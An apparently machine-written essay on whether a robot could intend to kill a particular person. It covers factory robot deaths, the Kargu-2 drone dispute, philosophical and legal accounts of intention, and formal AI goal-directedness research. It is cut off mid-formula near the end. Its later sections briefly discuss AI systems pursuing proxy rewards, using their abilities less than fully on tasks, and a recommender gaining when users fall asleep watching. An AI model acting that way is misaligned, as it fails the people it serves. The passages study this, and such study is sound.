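# Could a robot form its own intent to kill a particular person?

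## What would it mean for a robot to intend a killing?

To intend a killing is to commit oneself to bringing about a person's death, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Law and ordinary morality both treat this as more serious than causing a death by accident. Philosophers, criminal lawyers and AI researchers have all asked, often in different terms, whether an artificial system could intend to kill a particular person without being told to. This is a separate question from whether robots kill people, which they have done since the 1970s.

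### Two deaths in factories

On 4 July 1981 Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, went past a safety barrier to look at a malfunctioning robot. He had not followed the instructions for shutting it down, and he apparently switched it on by accident. The robot's arm killed him by pushing him against a gear-milling machine. Other workers could not stop the robot because they did not know how to operate it. Labour inspectors later blamed a lack of regulation and the staff's unfamiliarity with the machines. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around the remaining two.

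Robert Williams died this way before Urada, whom many accounts wrongly call the first. Williams, aged 25, was killed on 25 January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where he and two colleagues ran a five-storey automated storage system. One-ton carts with mechanical arms fetched castings from the shelves. Williams climbed into the racks to get parts by hand because the inventory readings were wrong or, by another account, because the system was too slow. On the third level, a cart struck him from behind. His family sued the manufacturer, Litton Industries. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, they claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near, and the jury awarded them $10 million after two and a half hours. Litton eventually settled without admitting negligence. It then tried to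 recover its costs from Ford, which had not sent Williams to Litton's training or made him shut down the system before he went in. The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled for Ford in 1987.

So the courts spent years on who was to blame for Williams's death, and the candidates were two companies; no one suggested that the cart was to blame. Newspaper coverage of robot deaths was less sober. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, recalled a clipping about the Akashi death from the *Philadelphia Inquirer* and asked why a Philadelphia paper had reported an industrial accident in Japan when machines kill workers somewhere every day. He answered that the public imagined a robot might have a mind and "evil intentions", and so might be capable of murder as well as homicide. Six months after that clipping, *Beware of robots!* (1982), in New Zealand's *The Press*, repeated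 a London report that a robot in a Japanese car factory had gone berserk and killed a man, probably a garbled version of the same accident. It also announced a new safety guide to keep factory robots "subservient".

The words "berserk" and "subservient" imply a will. The investigators did not need them, because they could explain each death completely without mentioning anything the machine wanted or believed about the man. A switch was on, a man stood in the path of an arm, and the arm moved as it always did. In 1985 the International Labour Organization cited the 1981 accident and attributed most robot mishaps to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. The Hustle's *What happens when a robot kills someone?* counted 61 robot-related deaths and injuries in the United States over 25 years and concluded that the robot usually kills because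 it is too stupid, and that blame for negligence usually falls on the manufacturer.

### Cause, instrument and author

A machine can cause a death by malfunctioning, or by working as designed in a place where a person happens to be. It can also be the instrument of a human decision to kill, as a rifle is, or it can intend the death itself. Public argument about "killer robots" is almost entirely about machines as instruments, although its vocabulary, especially the word "autonomous", makes it sound like an argument about intention.

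The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once somebody has activated it, selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. It strikes when something in its surroundings matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The person who launches it does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC gave this definition to a meeting of government experts in 2021, and *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the laws of war by Petra Rešlová, reprints the statement. A weapon can meet the definition without much intelligence, and a land mine arguably does. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar whose emissions it picks up.

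The best-known case is in the same collection. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described an offensive in Libya a year earlier, in which forces loyal to the Tripoli government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel said that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down" convoys and men. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself with machine vision. The panel added that operators had programmed the weapons to attack without a data link.

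Headlines followed about the first people killed by an autonomous robot, but the panel had not stated that anyone died in an attack without human supervision, or that the drones were offline when they struck. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, thought its wording heavily implied as much. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more doubtful, and pointed out that missiles and howitzers were in use in the same fighting, so nobody could easily say which weapon had killed whom. The manufacturer's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, flatly denied that the drones had attacked without human control. The EurAsian Times quoted him as insisting on "a manual operator pressing a button", who could still call off the strike. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* carried a similar denial from the Turkish official İsmail Demir. The matter has never been settled and may never be, because, as Kallenborn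 noted, a Kargu-2 choosing its own target looks exactly like one under manual control.

This dispute matters less to the question of intent than it seems to. Suppose the drone did fly offline and kill a soldier. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that this would open no gap in accountability, since military commanders always answer for the weapons they employ, supervised or not. The same seems true of intention. Somebody decided that men matching a certain description should die in a certain area, and the drone found one. The drone did more than the cart at Flat Rock, since a drone that tracks a running man adjusts its course to his. Such behaviour is *goal-directed*, meaning that it is best explained by an outcome it tends to bring about, and that it changes when the route to that outcome changes.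 But the commander chose the outcome. "Autonomous" here means that no human being picks the target at the last moment, not that the weapon has ends of its own, which is roughly what the word means in moral philosophy.

Diplomats are still arguing over the last-moment sense. In March 2026 the drone-warfare specialist Federico Borsari said in Rudaw's *AI still not making kill decisions in drone warfare* that, on the available evidence, AI supported human targeting and had not replaced it. In November the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act at once to preserve human control over the use of force. The 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva that week but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to the Swiss law professor Andreas Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).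 JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Such a treaty would govern who may delegate a killing to a machine, so it could be urgent even if no machine ever intends anything.

### A robot that sometimes hurts people

A harm might seem to be a machine's own doing once its maker can no longer predict what the machine will do. The artist Alexander Reben built a robot that illustrates this idea. It either pricks a person's finger with a lancet or leaves the finger alone, and Reben says he cannot predict which. The security company Sophos reported that he called it the first robot "to autonomously and intentionally break Asimov's first law". Under that law, from Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

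Reben's case for the claim is better than it first sounds. He thinks his robot differs from other devices that can hurt people because it spares some people and hurts others. A land mine, he said, always goes off when somebody steps on it, so it decides nothing. If you put your hand in a running blender, you made the decision, and an armed drone has a person in charge.

Paul Ducklin, a Sophos staff member, replied in the comments that a truly unpredictable choice must be random, and so is not a decision in the sense Reben needs. A reader added that to break a law intentionally, one must be aware of the law and understand what hurting a person means. Ducklin's point is the more basic of the two. If a land mine used an electronic coin toss to explode under half the people who stepped on it, its choice of victims would be unpredictable, but nobody would say it intended to kill them. Intentions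 can also be easy to predict. A hired killer who has never failed to carry out a contract is highly predictable and clearly intends to kill. If a visitor asked why the robot had pricked her and not her husband, an accurate answer would describe a circuit or a number, not anything the robot was trying to achieve. Reben did have a purpose, which was to get people to argue about the robot.

### What intending is

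That visitor's question is close to the one on which the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built her account. In *Intention* (1957), she proposed that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. If someone asks why you knocked the cup over and you say that a noise made you jump, you have given a cause, and the question does not apply in that sense. It also does not apply if you say that you did not know you were knocking the cup over.

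Anscombe's main example is a killing. A man pumps water into the cistern of a house, and someone has poisoned the source. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is working the pump. He works the pump to fill the cistern, and he fills the cistern to poison the people who live there, who are the leaders of a murderous regime. Each answer redescribes the same arm movement by giving a further aim, and the movement is intentional under all of these descriptions. It may not be intentional under descriptions of its other effects, such as making a clicking noise. In a second version, the man knows about the poison but is only doing his usual job. If someone asks why he is poisoning the household, he says that he did not care about that and wanted his pay. On Anscombe's criteria he knowingly poisons them but does not do so intentionally, though few people would think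 that this clears him of blame.

Under this test, someone might say, at a stretch, that the arm at Akashi swung in order to do the next job on the gears. But the question of why it crushed Urada can be answered only with causes, so even if the arm had an aim, there is no ground for saying that it aimed to crush him. Crediting the arm with any aim is also open to challenge, because the aim seems to belong to the engineers who set it up. Anscombe thought that animals have intentions even though they can't answer questions, and a cat stalking a bird plainly has an aim. Her account is less helpful for a machine that somebody else has made for a purpose.

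In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a reason for acting is a pair of states: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The heir wants his uncle's money and believes that the pills will bring it to him. Davidson also argued, controversially, that the pair must *cause* the action. People often have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason, and the word "because" must somehow distinguish the reason they acted on from the one they merely had.

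Davidson recognized that even causation is not quite enough. He later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the death they gave him a reason to bring about, yet he did not kill the man intentionally. The desire and belief have to cause the act in the right way, and no one has given a generally accepted account of what that way is. The same problem would arise for machines. If a man died and a system was found to contain a state that represented his death as desirable, it would still be unclear whether that state had caused the death through an intention or through a fault.

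Davidson's pair also does little to explain intentions that a person has not yet acted on, which are central to premeditated murder. Michael Bratman took them as his starting point in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). For Bratman, an intention is a settled plan, whereas a desire is one consideration among many and may never lead to anything. An intention stays in place unless the person has reason to reconsider. It also requires further planning. If I intend to be in Boston on Tuesday, I have to work out how to get there. Finally, it rules out options that would defeat it, so I do not seriously consider a dinner in Chicago that night.

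He tested the account on two bomber pilots who both want to win a war. The Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school so that the enemy will lose heart and surrender. The Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory, and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school beside it. Both expect the same number of dead children and both go ahead, but only the Terror Bomber intends the deaths. He has to work out how to kill the children, including when the school is full and which bomb to use. If a colleague suggests a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he must reject it as incompatible with his plan. The Strategic Bomber foresees the deaths but doesn't have to work out how to bring them about, so he has no such reason to reject the suggestion. If the children left early, he would be relieved and would still bomb the factory.

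The three accounts disagree more about the nature of the mind than about cases. Bratman's is easier to apply to a machine because it describes what a system would do over time, such as searching for means, persisting, and rejecting alternatives that would let the victim live. This advantage is limited, because a system might also do these things on someone's orders. A contract killer's plan is fully his intention in Bratman's sense, even if someone else thought of it first. It is less clear whether the same holds for a machine under orders, which is why the phrase "on its own account" matters.

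### What the law asks

Lawyers have needed workable distinctions about intent for much longer than engineers have. For a serious crime, common-law systems generally require both a prohibited act and a culpable state of mind, or *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). *Mens rea* does not depend on remorse, and Dennett observed that a killer who feels nothing is no less guilty for it. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which many US states have drawn on, sorts culpable states of mind into four grades.

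| Grade | State of mind about the death | Usual offence under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the death is the person's conscious object | Murder |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the death is practically certain to follow | Murder |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death | Manslaughter, or murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life |
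| Negligence | The person ought to have been aware of such a risk and was not | Negligent homicide |

Anscombe's pumper who only wants his pay acts knowingly, and the Code would treat him as a murderer along with the man who wants the household dead. English law reaches a similar result by a different rule. Murder there requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, and the courts have had to decide whether a defendant who foresaw that result but did not want it can be said to have intended it. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, killing him. The House of Lords held that a jury in such a case may find intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated that it was. The trial judge had referred to a "substantial risk", a weaker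 condition, and the Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Later judges have read this as a rule of evidence, under which jurors who are sure that both conditions are met may find that the defendant intended the result but do not have to.

Lawyers, then, often treat foresight as intention, which matters a great deal for machines because software commonly predicts the results of its own actions. A driving system that calculated that its present course would almost certainly kill someone, and stayed on it, would have something like the content of the Code's second grade without any of the first. The lawyer Gabriel Hallevy has argued that criminal law could be extended to machines much as it already covers corporations. The Hustle quoted him as defining awareness, for legal purposes, as the capacity to absorb sense data and process it into an internal image. Many machines already meet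 that standard. The article went on to suggest that such machines might be charged with *intent* to murder, but this doesn't follow, because a machine can form an internal image of a man without aiming at his death. Here "intention" has the narrower sense illustrated by Bratman's two pilots, in which foreseeing a death, even with certainty, is not enough to count as intending it.

### What a machine would need

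Language-model agents, rather than factory arms, have made this a live question. A *language model* is an AI system that its developers train on large amounts of text to continue it, and then usually train further to follow instructions. Much of this further training is *reinforcement learning*, in which behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more frequent. A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, with memory and a loop that lets it act over many steps. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so it is less easy to say, as one could of the arm at Akashi, that any aim in it was the engineers' aim. Anscombe's question also becomes harder to use, because a language model will give a fluent reply when asked why it did something, whether or not the reply has anything to do with what produced the behaviour.

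For one of these systems to intend a particular person's death on its own account, several things would have to be true together. It would need a goal, which could be the death itself or something the death serves. Philosophers call an outcome that an agent seeks for its own sake a final goal, and one that it seeks because it helps with something else an instrumental goal. A killing can be either. For the heir with the pills, who has nothing against his uncle, it is an instrumental goal.

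To intend a killing, a robot would need to believe that its action will kill. Image software that sorts shapes into "person" and "vehicle" may guide an explosive very accurately without having anything that amounts to the thought that a person can die. The robot would also need to have a particular victim in mind. An autonomous weapon's target profile describes a kind of person, and the weapon kills whoever fits it. To intend to kill Robert Williams, a robot would need some way to identify him, even after he changes his clothes or moves house.

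The motive would have to be the machine's own, which is the hardest condition to state. The motive can have causes, since human motives also have causes, such as genes, upbringing and what other people say. Reben's robot shows that adding chance does not give a machine a motive of its own. The condition excludes at least the case in which a machine carries out a killing that someone ordered. How much more it excludes depends on whether a motive that training produced, but no trainer wanted, belongs to the machine or is only a defect in it.

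Last, the robot would need to be able to plan. It would have to find means to its goal, notice when they fail, and keep the goal while it looks for others. A system that couldn't do this might produce violent sentences about a man, or even have something like a wish that he were dead, but it could not have the settled plan that Bratman describes. Whether the robot would also have to be conscious is in dispute. The Model Penal Code uses the phrase "conscious object", but it was written with human defendants in mind, so there was no reason to consider whether something could have a purpose without being conscious.

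## When does a machine have goals?

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. The thermostat tends to bring about an outcome and makes up for at least one kind of disturbance, so its behaviour seems to count, if only just, as goal-directed. But few people would say it wants the room to be warm. Since an intention to kill requires a goal, it matters whether "goal" means the same thing for a thermostat as for the heir with the pills.

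### The robot that shoots at blue

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. The robot rolls forward, sweeps its camera and measures how blue the picture is. If the blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at that part of the scene and rolls on. Someone watching would conclude that it wants to destroy all blue objects. A hospital might use it to kill cancer cells marked with a blue dye, or a government might use it against terrorists who wear blue uniforms.

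If someone puts a lens over the camera that inverts the colours, blue things look yellow and yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to stop this, because its program doesn't mention lenses. It then shoots yellow objects and leaves the blue ones alone. A machine that wanted blue things gone would have had a reason to avoid the lens or remove it or, failing that, would have learned to shoot whatever now looked yellow.

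Alexander's other trick is a grey projector that throws a blue hologram into the room. The robot fires through the image on every visit and never hits the projector. Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches it exactly how projectors work. The robot still fires at the image, because the module's knowledge has no effect on the laser. Intelligence inside a machine is relevant to the machine's goals only if it guides what the machine does.

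In "The Blue-Minimizing Robot", Scott Alexander describes a robot programmed to fire a laser at anything blue. He concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The government department that ordered the robot wanted to kill terrorists who wore blue uniforms, but the code only tells the robot to fire when it detects blue. If it shot a man in a blue uniform, the only answer to Anscombe's question "Why?", which asks for an agent's reason for acting, would be that its camera had detected blue.

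This may be too strict. A thermostat is just as easy to fool, since a candle beside the sensor will leave the rest of the room cold, yet engineers still call its set temperature a goal. Perhaps the robot also has a goal but is bad at reaching it in odd conditions. *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021) considers what would follow if developers had trained the robot by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each blue object it destroyed. The robot would then look like a real but badly designed minimiser of blue. The essay imagines an improved version that notices that blue dye and cancer don't quite coincide, suspects that its reward was a rough stand-in for destroying cancer cells, and asks its programmers which they meant. That robot might well cope with the lens. But the essay grants that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce this behaviour and that someone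 would have to design it in. Knowing what a machine's trainers rewarded is therefore not enough to tell us what goal it has, if any.

### The intentional stance

Dennett approached such cases by asking how best to predict what the system will do. One can predict it from physics (the physical stance) or from what it was built to do (the design stance). One can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. People predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and looking for good moves, not by tracing currents through a chip. Dennett held that if this strategy works reliably for a system, then the system has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

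An obvious objection is that this makes goals too easy to attribute. A falling stone could "want" to reach the ground. Worse, any behaviour perfectly serves some goal if we may invent the goal afterwards. A man who trips on the stairs has done exactly what he would have done if he had wanted to fall in just that way.

Dennett's defence was that the stance has to predict something that a plainer description does not. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through his examples. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The paper puts AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, at the opposite end from the stone, considering only the part that proposes moves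 without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part would have to list a vast number of apparently arbitrary numerical weights, whereas "it wants to win" is far shorter and predicts a good deal.

This excludes the stone, but whether something has goals now seems to depend partly on who is predicting it and what they can calculate. A being that could calculate AlphaGo's moves from all of its weights would not need to mention winning. Dennett thought that such a being would still miss a real pattern, but his critics have never been satisfied with this answer.

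### Three attempts at a definition

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They define a *device* as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as something that picks the best action for some goal, apart from occasional errors. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device rules under consideration, and G its probability averaged over all the goals. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

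P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

They tested this on a marker moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible device rules chose the next move from the last move and whatever was directly ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. In one run the marker went straight to the magenta balloon. The natural logarithm of D was −18.16 and that of G was −11.31, a difference of 6.85. The behaviour was therefore about 940 times as probable if the marker was an agent as if it was a device (e^6.85 ≈ 940), which makes P(agent) 0.999. The method also classified a marker as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. It classified a marker that ran in circles as a device. It did the same with one that followed the walls, because the rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" explained all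 its moves, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid the walls. Alexander's robot would presumably be classified as a device too.

This method is flawed because it looks only at what a system actually did. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is ideal for stopping the water, but the rock would have been no bigger if the pipe had been wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions had different effects on the world.

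Their example is a mouse standing on ice in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left the rest of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now the experimenter changes q to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. Going left has become the better choice. If we write π(q) for the policy that the mouse settles on, the test is whether

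π(0.9) ≠ π(0.1)

A mouse that switches to the left passes, but a clockwork mouse that always turns right fails, even though both did equally well before the change. The experimenter can also alter p by making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that was trying to get the cheese would then learn to set off away from it on purpose.

The same method can separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition and stresses that the definition is functional, so a system can meet it whether or not the system has experiences.

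If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy is fixed once training ends and only retraining would change it. A language-model agent is harder to classify because its weights are usually fixed too, but it can change course within a single task when someone tells it that the circumstances have changed.

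Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree. For them, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices better by supposing that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. They first model pursuers of the goal at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. A number β stands for competence, and a pursuer chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected value of d). For a single choice among n options, the score is

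MEG = max over β of the average of [log p_β(d) − log(1/n)]

where the average is over the choices the system really makes. (MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".)

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it eight times out of ten. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The pursuer that best predicts this mouse has β = log 2. It gives the cheese a weight of 2 and the other side a weight of ½, so it heads for the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Even a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because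 the score measures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would fix this.

They also had to deal with the case of the man on the stairs. If a goal may refer to the system's own actions, any system that never varies its behaviour gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They therefore measure only goals about things outside the system, such as where the cheese ends up. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. A score also reflects only the conditions in which the system was measured. Alexander's robot might score well for removing blue in an ordinary room and badly once the lens was on.

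### Language models with a given task

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both how a language model behaves and what happens inside it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model could see the whole map. The 300 grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the model attempted each one ten times.

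The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It chose the best move every time on open floors, but only 66.6% of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

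The experimenters then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it could handle an instrumental goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model picked it up in only 17% of attempts. This drop is roughly what someone applying Kenton and colleagues' test would look for once the key no longer does anything. But the key still had some influence. Of the moves that were not optimal, 75% went towards the useless key, and when two equally short paths led to the goal, the model took the one with a key on it about two times in three. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games.

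They used *probes*, which are small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The best probe correctly identified what was in a given square about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the model's own position and the goal within two squares of the truth, though it was poor at identifying walls. An average of 57.9% of the model's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on the grid the probe decoded. The researchers also used probes to look for plans. After the model had reasoned in text about its move, a probe identified the move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before the reasoning, it identified the next five moves in order 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

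This is suggestive, but it does not establish that the model has a goal. Across all its moves, the model's behaviour fitted the decoded map slightly less well than the real one (about 82% against 87%). The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as right. When they altered the model's internal activity directly, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once and at particular points in the text. A probe can therefore read the map, but it remains unclear how much the map influences the model's moves.

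Failure in a maze might show a lack of ability or a lack of effort, and the measures described so far do not separate the two well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities towards a given goal, and they score it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

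Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give a tower of 15 cm, and a model with its skill at measuring should manage 18 cm. If it builds a tower of 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. An unskilled model can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

To find the middle term, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately and simulated what a model with those skills could do. They used three to five blocks, and a model could learn the blocks' heights only by taking noisy measurements, as many as it liked. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than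 when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models kept roughly the same ranking from task to task, which is some evidence that the score measures something real about them. All eight are now old, though, so the scores are a poor guide to present systems.

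### Whose goal, and which one?

In both studies, the goal came from a prompt the researchers wrote. Whether a system could set its own goals is a separate question. The goal of reaching the square came from outside the model, but it is part of the agent if we count the instructions and the loop that runs the model as part of the agent too. The same difficulty arose with the thermostat. It matters for guilt because a wide enough boundary around the agent also includes the people who trained the model and gave it the task.

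The results also depend on which candidate goals researchers test. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, so a model that takes too few measurements could be pursuing brevity effectively. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar problem in a grid when they enlarged the target area from one square to four. The optimal policy always went to the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had been given.

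In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such problems have no general solution. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it is unclear whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. Any goal stated as a list of conditions can be given one more condition, and an observer may never be able to tell from the mouse's behaviour which version it has. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse strolling about may do the same things. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both of them zero, which correctly attributes no goal to the strolling mouse but fails to detect the other's goal. When two mice respond to each other, the calculations soon become unmanageable.

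They also argue that looking inside a system does not settle what goals it has. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, so part of what makes cheese its goal lies in the world and not in its head. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. They infer that the same goal can take too many physical forms for a probe to recognise. Very simple networks are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Arghal and colleagues did recover the approximate location of a model's goal square from its activity while it worked, though a system can represent where a square is without wanting to get there.

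Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. They accept that such measures may still be useful in suitable settings, but think researchers would do better to watch how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations. One can accept most of their argument and resist the conclusion. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference, but once someone has chosen the frame, the speed is a matter of fact. In the same way, once an investigator has specified the system and the competing goals, it is a matter of fact which goal predicts the behaviour better, or whether the behaviour would change if its effects did. The same puzzles arise for people. A jury could be sure that the heir was after his uncle's money even though no one could say exactly under which description he wanted it. Jurors need only rule out the rival explanations that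 matter to the case, and for a machine this would mean causal tests aimed at one particular outcome.

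## How could one test what a machine intends, and against whom?

Suppose a delivery robot kills a woman called Ann without being told to, and its logs show that it predicted her death before it moved. The prediction doesn't prove that the robot meant to kill her, because Bratman's Strategic Bomber also predicts that children will die, without intending their deaths. If the children were certain to die that night anyway, the Terror Bomber, who bombs in order to kill them, could stay at home, but the Strategic Bomber would still have a factory to destroy. Several researchers have turned this difference into definitions precise enough to apply to a machine, at least in theory.

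### Would it have acted anyway?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with an agent whose beliefs are probabilities over models of what causes what, and whose preferences are a utility function, which gives a number to each way the world might turn out. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

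In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth nothing, and going to jail is worth −200. If the chance of jail is one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, leaving the bomb at home would be worth 100, so Louis would leave it there. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, leaving it at home would be worth 0, so he would still plant it. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

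Suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis and planting the bomb is still worth 80. If Rufus were certain to die, staying at home would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. The same holds with the two victims reversed. The simple rule therefore implies that he intends neither death, which is absurd. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if certain, would leave him no reason to act. Here that set contains both deaths, because staying at home would be worth 100 if both were certain, so he intends both. Using the smallest set excludes mere by-products.

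A person can act in order to affect something and get the wrong result. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a lung to save a patient with cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add the condition that an intended result must be the best one the agent thought possible.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in this last step. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and earns points whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest score. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule, the only viewing the algorithm intends is on the nights when the user falls asleep, which it cannot influence. Ward and colleagues therefore define intention for particular outcomes in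 particular circumstances, and prove that, on their definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

Their account uses a causal diagram in which a square stands for the agent's decision, circles for things that may happen, and a diamond for the agent's utility. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through the outcome to its utility, which means that the agent can influence the outcome and the outcome matters to it. For example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's car as well. Arrows run from his decision to both the insurance money and the car, but only the money has an arrow to his utility, so on this account he didn't intend to destroy the car. A path through an outcome doesn't prove that the agent intended it, because intent also depends on the probabilities and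 utilities in the diagram.

The core of the definition is a comparison with some other action that the agent could have taken. An agent intended to cause an outcome by doing *a* if guaranteeing that another action, *a′*, also caused it "would make *a′* just as good for the agent". As a formula, the condition is

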